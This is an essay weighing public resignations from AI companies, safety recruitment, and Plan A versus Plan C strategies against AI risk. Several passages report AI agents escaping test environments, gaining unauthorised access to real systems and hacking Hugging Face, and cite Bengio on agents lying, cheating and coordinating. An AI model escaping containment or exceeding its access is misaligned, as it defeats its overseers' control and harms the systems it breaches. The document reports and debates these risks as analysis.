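Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani reported, and paddo counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to paddo, he had already been drafting it, so the resignation did not prompt the bill, though it may have brought it more attention.

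Executives also responded. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace the development of the most capable AI, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Citing safety concerns, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*), but Nolan had written days earlier that OpenAI's plans were already slipping towards 2027.

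Some of the companies' more substantial steps came before Coxon left. Both had paused some training while they investigated what their AI agents had done over the summer, and Nolan attributed this partly to the employees' July statement. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The resignation probably influenced what executives said that week and how soon they said it, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the companies built.

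Coxon himself came to doubt the companies' sincerity. In November he told an audience at Stanford that they gave only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving en masse (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, the possibility of a mass departure does influence the companies, but so far it has mostly changed what they say about slowing down.

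The main rival explanation for the public alarm is the behaviour of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced over the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the most serious incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Bengio wrote about such incidents in a September essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, and based his speech to the UN Security Council later that month on them. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined some 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international regulator and for companies to make such breaches public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) linked the letter to the security incidents. All this could easily have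 happened if Coxon had not resigned.

But the incidents do not explain everything. More than a thousand employees had signed the July statement, and it caused far less alarm than there was in September. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) linked the recent growth in public fear to staff who had resigned and given warnings. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried the ground, and Coxon happened to strike the next match.

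An earlier resignation from the same company supports Lambert's argument. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that reached about a million people, according to paddo. Coxon's warning seven months later reached roughly 170 times as many. Sharma had led research on safeguards and Coxon had worked on pretraining, so expertise in safety can't explain the difference. The wording might explain some of it, since Coxon accused two companies by name of endangering everybody's lives.

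Preparation also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to spread them. If the alarm needed both a frightening summer and a credible insider, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each caused. People who encourage resignations can help only with the second.

### The departures of 2023 and 2024

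Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and said the company had acted very responsibly. Leaving was not much of a sacrifice for someone close to retirement. People believed him because of his expertise and because he no longer had an employer to protect.

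Later that month, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's departure helped make that fear respectable, though the release of ChatGPT six months earlier and a widely reported call for a pause in March may also have contributed. His departure did not noticeably slow Google, which released its Gemini models that December. Little safety research was lost, since Hinton did not run a safety team. His case is unusual, because few people of his standing would give up so little influence by resigning.

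The departures from OpenAI in 2024 did more harm. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. John Schulman took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, estimated that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left by then, leaving about 16 people.

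OpenAI kept employing safety researchers, and after Coxon resigned, two of them publicly favoured a slowdown. But it did not restore the Superalignment team. Counting the people a company hires after a departure can therefore be misleading, because it may replace every researcher without replacing a team that had its own leaders and a claim to a fixed share of the company's computing power.

Kokotajlo won the clearest concession. When he left in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to promise never to disparage it, and said he would lose shares he had already earned if he didn't. He refused, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI released former staff from such promises, and he kept the shares. Like the Google engineers who opposed Maven, he benefited from objecting to something specific that the company could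 give up without much harm. His departure also had later effects. He went on to lead the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, and on the day Coxon resigned he was warning Joe Rogan's podcast audience about AI.

Most of the others went back to building AI: Leike and Schulman at Anthropic, and Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, a company he founded. OpenAI lost some of these people to competitors, so their departures did little to reduce the total effort spent on advanced AI.

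It is harder to tell how many people have left because of Coxon or Bengio, since ordinary turnover would hide their departures. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks employment data, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. A company of 3,000 people that loses a third of its staff every two years loses about 40 a month. Twenty more resignations over half a year would be almost impossible to notice from outside unless the people leaving explained why. If all twenty came from a safety team of 30, however, the team would lose two-thirds of its members.

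### Whether each warning attracts less attention

Some people doubt the value of public resignations because they expect audiences to grow used to them. In the figures that paddo collected, Leike's announcement in May 2024 got 6 million views on X and Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million, which fits this expectation, but Coxon's then got 169 million. Three cases can't establish a trend, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen.

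They do suggest that attention is extremely uneven. The average of the three is about 59 million, which is not close to any of them, and the median is 6 million. Someone who urges a researcher to resign for publicity should therefore not expect the attention Coxon received. Lambert thought nobody involved, including Coxon, had known the posts would spread so far.

Audiences probably learn less from each successive resignation. The first researcher to give up a fortune over safety shows that at least one insider is sincerely afraid. A tenth shows that the fear is common, which matters less to people who already assume so. A later resignation can still be newsworthy if it reveals something, such as a dangerous test result that managers ignored. Employees on safety teams are the most likely to know of such a result, so the most informative resignations also tend to set back safety research the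 most.

Attention also fades before the person who attracted it can make full use of it. Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. By November, Coxon had a more definite proposal, that governments should limit training to 5 per cent of AI computing power and monitor chips to enforce the limit. When he presented it to about 200 people at Stanford, he said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". Someone who plans to resign in protest would do better to have a specific demand ready on the first day.

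When Coxon's interviewer asked what career advice he would give students, he said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own improvement. "After that," he said, "it's all politics for all of us." He did not tell students that evening to avoid the companies he had left.

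## Whether bringing more people in does good or harm

Coxon's advice to students assumed that a newcomer to AI could still do some good. People who encourage others to join the field usually point to what AI could do for medicine and science, or to how few people are trying to make it safe. The benefits would give almost any able person a reason to join, but the shortage is a reason only for those who would go on to do safety research, and some critics think even safety researchers do more harm than good.

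### What delay would cost

Dario Amodei, whose company would gain from new recruits, made the best-known case for the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of human progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He thought it might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and eliminate most cancers. If he is right, delaying AI also delays those treatments, and people will die in the meantime.

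The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, later examined the harm of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he found that even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. But in his models, the best strategy under many assumptions was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

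This argument depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the appeal in the earlier worked example, which delayed progress by a month, would lead to roughly 500,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 16,000. If AI would prevent every death, the reduction would have to be one in 1,600. Someone like Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, could easily believe that a month of extra safety research would achieve that. But the month could also raise the risk if the appeal left less careful people doing the work. Anyone who also counts future generations, whom Bostrom set aside, would accept a much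 longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

AI's potential medical benefits give little reason to recruit one more capabilities researcher. If someone equally good would otherwise take the post, recruiting that researcher wouldn't bring cures sooner. Amodei himself stressed that medical progress depends on more than intelligence, because experiments on living things take time and clinical trials are slow. Someone who wants treatments sooner might do more by improving trials, or by building specialised tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The benefits are a stronger objection to a boycott large enough to delay AI by years.

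### Whether safety research lacks people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. The total in 2022 was about 400. The estimate comes from listing the known organisations and guessing how many people each employs on safety, so it could be quite inaccurate. Even so, more AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* than there were people working full-time on safety a year earlier.

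When so few people work on a problem, each additional one should matter more. The training programme MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, estimated in 2023 that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that safety research had more easy problems left to solve, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation, which hardly affect the danger from AI. The estimate was a guess by an organisation that exists to train safety researchers, but the reasoning is plausible.

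However, the field can be short of researchers even when many people want to become one. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. One more average applicant would have had about a 5 per cent chance of a place and, if accepted, would have displaced somebody nearly as good. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that most employers were extremely selective and that some larger ones had plenty of work for new staff but no permission to hire them.

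In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that most jobs go to researchers who can advance an existing line of experiments. Teams of 10 to 30 people especially want someone who can manage researchers, and hardly any employers hire people to supply new ideas. *AI safety undervalues founders* partly blames funders, who held back the growth of young safety organisations, sometimes deliberately. An influential 2022 memo had warned that rapid recruitment would dilute the field's quality. Frontier AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

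The case for encouragement is strong for an experienced manager or a potential founder, and much weaker for a lecture hall of students. Many people are already looking for jobs in AI safety, and someone who starts a good safety organisation creates jobs for them, whereas another student adds to the number looking.

### Where the recruits end up

Critics of recruitment fear that people who enter the field to make AI safe will end up making it more powerful. Safety and capabilities research require similar skills, and capabilities research has far more jobs. Training programmes have some evidence on how often people make this switch.

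In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) responded. Of the respondents, 49 per cent said they were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI, and 29 per cent said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS therefore reported that 78 per cent were doing safety work. One person, or 1.4 per cent, reported working on capabilities. In a correction, MATS listed three alumni in that category, two of whom had answered too late to be counted in the percentages. Two of the three did pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve safety.

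Respondents chose their own category, so 78 per cent is the share who considered their work safety research. Alumni who had moved into capabilities research may also have been less willing to answer. If a tenth of the roughly 85 people who did not reply were working on capabilities, the true share doing so would be about 6 per cent.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used a larger sample of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, but he used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye, without a formal definition, which jobs counted. In reply to a reader, he estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. Some of these may do security or policy work, so fewer than 30 may be doing capabilities research. But his 80 per cent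 presumably includes people on those companies' safety teams, whose work some critics would also consider harmful.

If Clay's figures are about right, the fellowships produced roughly 18 safety workers for every person at a frontier AI company outside a safety team. The fellowships would then have done more harm than good only if each of those company employees did at least 18 times as much harm as a safety worker did good, or if much of the safety work was itself harmful.

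The share of trainees at frontier companies is low even though many want to work there. In a survey of scholars who had extended their stay after a 2024 programme, MATS found that 61 per cent were working full-time on safety within five months and 17 per cent had no job. Most had aimed for a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. These findings date from December 2024, and the companies have hired many people since.

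These surveys also don't show what the training changed. In 2023 MATS believed that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject. If so, moving one of them from capabilities to safety gives safety a researcher and takes one from capabilities, while the few who end up in pretraining add little to the harm. But the programme deserves no credit for a scholar who would have done safety research anyway, unless the training made them better at it. A later survey, with 123 respondents, can't settle this, since MATS expects that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In September 2026, MATS admitted in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst could learn a lot by comparing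 fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Recruits who stay in safety research may still speed up AI, because safety research can unintentionally contribute to more powerful AI, an effect called a capability externality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. After pretraining, a language model just continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. They train another model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores.

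Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of the method in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down as a formula, and used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November, and other companies rushed to compete.

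The method made the small model do what people asked, but did not teach it more science than the large one knew. Doing what people asked was the aim of the safety research and also what customers would pay for. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and compared AI to a plane whose steering safety researchers work on. Once passengers trust the plane to land where they want, they demand a faster engine.

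Kidd was evenly divided on whether this method had accelerated AI unnecessarily. The idea was already circulating, so someone else would probably have developed it soon. He thought that if ChatGPT had come a year or two later, the safety field, which was tiny then, would not have achieved much in the extra time. The attention ChatGPT attracted helped the field grow, and better models made new kinds of safety research possible.

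Suppose the method brought dangerous AI forward by one year. At its 2022 size, the field would have lost about 400 researcher-years of preparation. If the publicity then brought in 200 people who would not have joined otherwise, they would have made up for the loss in two years. This supports Kidd's view of the past, but it also suggests that a similar externality would do more harm now. A year's acceleration in 2025 would have meant losing 1,100 researcher-years, and few people still need a release like ChatGPT to convince them that AI matters.

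A useful test for a piece of safety research is whether a company that cared only about profit would pay for it. Such a company would readily pay for work on getting models to follow instructions, so a recruit who does this work probably speeds up sales and takes a job that someone else would have filled. Methods for detecting whether a future model is hiding its aims have less commercial value today, so a recruit who works on them is more likely to do research that otherwise wouldn't get done, and less likely to bring the next release forward.

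### Reputation, and the companies that worried people founded

A recruit can also help a company by making it look responsible. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, thought that Anthropic's reputation for safety was already helping it hire, though the main evidence was Leike's move and a few similar cases. If so, a respected safety researcher who joins Anthropic may attract engineers who then work on capabilities. Hiring engineers from OpenAI may slow OpenAI as much as it speeds up Anthropic, but hiring those who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI increases the total amount of capabilities work.

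Recruitment could backfire most seriously if someone who becomes worried about AI founds a company to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. According to Lazzaro, they had left over concerns that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Both companies began as responses to another developer's supposed carelessness and became two of the strongest competitors in the field.

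Google would probably have built powerful AI without companies like OpenAI, since it had the money and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But it had been slow to release chatbots to the public, and OpenAI's ChatGPT put it under pressure to catch up. OpenAI probably made today's AI arrive sooner, though nobody knows by how much. If the spread of worry about AI is to blame for these companies, it also deserves credit for most of the AI safety field, which the same arguments helped to create.

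Very few people who hear a warning about AI will found a frontier company, but one who does may have more effect than all the others combined. Rare successes matter too. MATS reports that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded safety start-ups. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. An alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. A survey of 72 people can give some evidence about typical careers, but it would probably miss the founder who had the most effect.

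### Ellen's argument against safety jobs at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen, a long-time organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, thinks that safety researchers should stay away from the companies. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety researchers cannot find general ways to contain AI as fast as engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world.
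2. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
3. Competition leads companies to move staff to commercial work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues cloud people's judgement.
4. The companies use their safety work to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.
5. Therefore, doing technical safety research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is harmful in expectation.

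Ellen gives little support for the opening claim, and Kidd's experience suggests otherwise. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that language models understood human values better than many people had expected, and that researchers could get useful work out of them before any obvious sign of powerful scheming. He added that the field was far from safe. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments at two companies, which gives Ellen's claim more weight. But a failure to contain particular models doesn't show that no general method exists.

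The claim about products is sound for work like reinforcement learning from human feedback. The worry about inspiring colleagues seems weaker, because a company can use the same findings to restrict a model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The evidence that managers reassign safety staff was a rumour about Google DeepMind that Ellen reported third-hand and said he could not confirm. A researcher who has to switch to commercial work can resign, which limits the damage unless shares and habit have made leaving too hard.

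On reputation, a commenter replied that if one researcher refuses, the company will hire someone less able and less concerned, and will advertise its safety work a little less effectively. Ellen answered that this considers only one person's choice. If the whole safety community stopped endorsing these jobs, he argued, its members and the public would realise that the companies were doing harm and might start to restrict them. He accepts that discouragement leaves the companies with worse staff and counts this as an advantage, writing that he would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs".

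That could work if disrepute quickly led to regulation and the weaker staff also built weaker AI. But a company can attract excellent engineers who don't care about its reputation among safety researchers, and it would then have dangerous models and nobody inside to report on them. Ellen urged employees to disclose wrongdoing, such as the use of copyrighted books in training data, so that publishers could sue. His own plans therefore depend on the company employing people with a conscience, since others are unlikely to do that.

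### Rogero's answer that it is always no

Joe Rogero, another critic of the companies, says that when promising software engineers ask whether to work at one, his answer is always no. His argument has these steps:

1. Frontier AI companies mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and none is on track to align AI that surpasses people.
2. Without a reliable way to align it, making AI more powerful brings human extinction closer.
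3. Most safety work at the companies enables or excuses this without solving the hardest problems.
4. A new employee cannot steer the company and is badly placed to warn the public.
5. Anyone good enough to get research work there could do good research elsewhere, and policy needs people more urgently.
6. Therefore, nobody should take a job there.

The conclusion is too strong even if all the premises are true. If most safety work at the companies is useless or harmful, some of it may still be worth doing, and a person might have an offer to do that work. Rogero elsewhere calls his advice a very strong default, which fits his premises better than "always".

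One reader asked how anybody would align AI if the companies building it employed no alignment researchers. Rogero replied that he was mainly talking about whether companies should add more of them, and that capabilities staff could probably apply methods that outsiders had published. This may be true of a finished method with clear instructions, but it is less convincing for a half-developed one, which somebody at the company has to understand, adapt, and defend when it delays a release.

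Rogero's doubts about warnings from employees are reasonable in general. He expects companies to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and thinks that an employee gets only one chance to speak out and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. Coxon is a counterexample, since he was a recent recruit who revealed almost nothing secret and still reached a huge audience. He could reach it only because he had taken the kind of job that Rogero tells people to refuse. But the hope of doing the same is a poor reason to take such a job, because few resignations attract so much attention.

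The most important objection is to the opening premise. Another reader accused Rogero of being fatalistic only about the companies. If they have a 20 per cent chance of aligning superintelligence, and one more researcher would raise it to 20.01 per cent, then with 8 billion lives at stake that researcher would save 800,000 lives in expectation, far more than people achieve in almost any other career. Someone defending Rogero replied that the researcher might also speed up the company, leaving nonprofit researchers less time to find a solution. If the lost time reduced the overall chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, the researcher would do more harm than good.

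Nobody can measure effects this small, so people estimate them from their beliefs about how hard alignment is. The critic complained that opponents of these jobs present their advice as common sense for anyone who fears extinction, when it depends on the controversial premise that companies will fail where nonprofits could succeed. The defender largely agreed that the advice depends on this premise, and justified it by arguing that the companies only pretend to work on alignment. The critic expected successful alignment work to look much like ordinary work on training models, which the companies are well placed to do.

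The objection also applies to Ellen, whose argument starts from the same claim that safety research can't keep up. It means that their advice should persuade only people who share their pessimism about alignment at the companies, though it doesn't show that either of them is wrong. Even that pessimism may not be enough, since Carlsmith thinks no company has an adequate plan and joined Anthropic anyway.

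### Which jobs do most good and least harm

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "working at an AI company" as one job. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured the benefits or the speed-up.

| Role | Likely benefit | Likely speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Small: mainly inside knowledge and credibility | Large |
| Alignment | Large if the methods work on more powerful AI, otherwise small | Small to large, depending on how much they improve products |
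| Security | Large: protects models from thieves and helps contain AI agents | Small |
| Evaluation | Large if someone acts on the results | Small, unless developers use the tests to improve their models |
| Policy | Large if it leads to good rules | Small, and possibly a slowdown |

A commenter on Ellen's post made the best argument for taking a pretraining job. Safety staff may not learn about everything their company is developing, and colleagues can easily dismiss their warnings as part of the job. An engineer who builds the models sees more and may be harder to ignore. Coxon's career fits this argument, but he spent three years helping to build the models before he spoke out. Persuading ten people to work on pretraining in the hope that one will give such a warning adds the work of all ten to building the models, even if none of them ever gives one.

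Someone recruited into alignment research may not need to join a frontier company. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that much research into how models work internally can use freely available models such as Qwen and Llama, which are about as capable as the frontier models of a year or so earlier. Research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from access to frontier models. Encouraging someone to do the first kind of research at a university or nonprofit avoids most of the harms Ellen describes, though a company can still use whatever that person publishes.

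Security is probably the role with the best balance of good over harm. A thief who copies a finished model gets it without paying for its training, and may remove its safeguards. Better security helps prevent this, and also helps stop AI agents from escaping. It has little effect on how fast a company can train the next model, although it might make managers more willing to build something dangerous. According to Kidd, security made up about 9 per cent of the MATS programme in January, compared with 27 per cent for evaluation.

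An evaluator's value depends on who sees the results. An evaluator at a company may persuade managers to delay a release, but the managers can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An independent evaluator can tell governments and the public, if the company grants access and permission to publish. The value of policy work depends even more on the employer. Someone who helps a government write testing rules may reduce the risk from every company at once, while a company's lobbyist may try to weaken those rules. Ellen expects AI companies to lobby mainly for their own profit, as he thinks other technology companies do. Before accepting an offer, a recruit can check which bills the company has supported and opposed.

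## Whether to stay so that the more careful company leads

A capabilities job at a frontier AI company does little directly for safety. Some people defend such jobs anyway, because they think humanity is more likely to survive if the most careful company leads. If they are right, an engineer who improves Anthropic's next model may be reducing the danger, and a warning that persuades the engineer to quit may increase it.

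Scott Alexander made this case in "Against SURA" in October 2026. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander says SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He interprets it as making three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously must quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever China does.

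In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause on AI, and Plan C, which covers everything people might do without one. He thinks Plan A is better and worth attempting, but that it probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking that countries comply, while Plan C needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously. He argues that telling those people to quit wrecks Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A.

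Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C as a race in which the careful companies widen their lead over the others as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe, which they release just before the less careful companies catch up. A company that reaches this point three months before its nearest rival can spend up to three months on safety and still be first.

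Decker, who agrees with Alexander, gives an economic reason for wanting a lead. A company can afford the monitoring and delay he recommends only if it is ahead and has some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks.

Plan C therefore gives careful people a reason to do capabilities research, because someone has to create the lead that the safety researchers will use. Most other arguments for working at an AI company apply only to safety jobs.

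### The trade-off in numbers

Someone who accepts Alexander's two plans can write the chance that humanity survives as:

survival = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Here p is the chance of a global pause, a is the chance of survival if there is one, and c is the chance of survival under Plan C. Suppose p is 0.2, a is 0.9 and c is 0.5. The chance of survival is then 0.58 (0.18 + 0.40). Now suppose a wave of resignations alarms the public enough to raise p by 0.05, but weakens the careful companies so much that c falls by 0.05. The chance of survival drops to 0.5625, so the resignations have done more harm than good. But if c starts at 0.1, the same two changes raise the chance of survival from 0.26 to 0.2625.

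| Survival under Plan C (c) | Overall survival if staff stay | Overall survival if staff quit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5625 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.2625 |

The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how much resignations would change p or c. But they show that two people can agree about everything resignations would do and still disagree about whether to encourage them, because the answer depends on c. With these changes, the break-even point is 0.15. People should want careful staff to stay if they think Plan C's chance of success is higher than that, and to leave if they think it is lower.

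Views on c differ widely. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave things a roughly 50% chance of going well even if humanity stays as reckless as it is. Soares expects disaster, so he would presumably put c close to zero. Mowshowitz isn't sure. He respects people who think alignment under Plan C is close to hopeless and says they have good arguments, but he isn't fully convinced.

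The table probably understates the pessimist's case. A fall of 0.05 reduces a c of 0.5 by a tenth but a c of 0.1 by half. It's odd to suppose that resignations would do so much more damage to a plan that hardly works. If they reduced c by a tenth in both cases, survival for the pessimist would rise from 0.26 to 0.2925, and the break-even point would rise to 0.36.

### Whether resignations hurt the fallback

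The calculation assumes that resignations help one plan and damage the other. Alexander and Mowshowitz each reject half of that. Alexander, as Mowshowitz reads him, thinks SURA is bad even for the chance of a global pause. If Alexander is right, encouraging people to quit does harm whatever the value of c. Mowshowitz thinks the actions Alexander discusses tend to help both plans, though not equally, in which case the value of c doesn't matter either. He grants that Plan C would suffer if every careful employee left, but he expects reasonable versions of the appeal to improve even Plan C's chances, though he admits he can't be sure of the direction.

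A few resignations might help Plan C, as Coxon's may have done by prompting executives to call for a slower pace. But if most of the careful staff leave, few will be left to do the alignment work that Plan C depends on. It could well be best for some of them to resign, but far from all, and someone who publishes an appeal for staff to resign can't control how many do.

Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, but he sees no reason why each person or group should do both. An advocacy group could campaign for a pause while researchers at Anthropic prepare in case it fails. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks campaigners should split their time. It is a weaker defence of SURA, because a group that urges those researchers to quit is also interfering with their preparation.

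According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who accept some combination of four assumptions. These are that alignment is almost hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence in these conditions is wrong whatever its results; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and bring about a pause. Mowshowitz calls these the key arguments for SURA, but says it could still be right if all four were false, because there may be other arguments for it.

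The value of a lead depends partly on whether racing for it also speeds up rivals. Suppose the careful company races and reaches dangerous AI after 24 months, three months before anyone else, so it has to release its model by month 27. If it had never raced, its rivals might have needed 30 months, because they would have had less competition and fewer ideas to copy. In that case, racing gave the company a three-month lead but also brought the danger three months closer for everyone.

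But three months at the end may be more valuable than three months now. Karnofsky expects that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could produce "millions of person-years" of work on alignment and other safety problems. If so, the trade in the example is excellent, but it works only if the company has AI it can trust with alignment research and uses that AI for alignment instead of building the next model.

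### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A company that stops unilaterally doesn't have to stop for good. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accused Alexander of attacking the weakest version of the idea, and noted that Alexander admits this deep into his own essay. In Irving's version, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI announces that it has stopped capabilities research, or at least its largest training runs. It moves the affected staff to alignment or to its products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead other companies to pause, the company resumes training.

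This avoids much of Alexander's objection. Suppose a company with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks and nobody follows. It loses about half its lead, but it keeps its staff and computers and gains six weeks of extra alignment work. The main drawback is timing. Plan C saves the lead for when AI is about to become dangerous, while a company that pauses now uses part of it on models that are less like the dangerous ones.

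Irving disputes the idea that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects and needs to know only what it is doing itself, whereas one that has promised to pause if others do must judge whether they have. If a rival cancels its largest training run but continues with hundreds of small experiments, the evidence is ambiguous, and the answer may depend on guesses about how the rival will respond in turn. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

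His proposal defends only one of the three demands in SURA, a unilateral stop by a company. It does little to support the demand that employees quit, because a company can restart a training run after six weeks, but an engineer who has publicly denounced an employer can't expect to get the job back if nobody else resigns. The proposal also depends on careful staff staying, since a company can only move people to alignment if they still work there. But it gives those staff something definite to ask for, and a refusal might be a good reason to leave.

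### How rivals would respond

Whether a pause or a mass departure helps depends heavily on what the other companies do next. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its competitors would think "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring people who want to be at the frontier. He also thought that if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, since the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but he judged that their staying away would make matters worse overall.

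Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his reasoning can be judged on its merits. He rejects the common description of the AI race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to go slower but speeds up for fear of the rest. He thinks many developers don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would race even if everyone else stopped.

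The disagreement is partly ethical. Karnofsky agrees that people should act as they would want others like them to act in cases such as littering, where everyone would be better off if nobody did it. He denies that this rule requires him to leave AI, because his decision to leave would have little connection with what most of his competitors decide.

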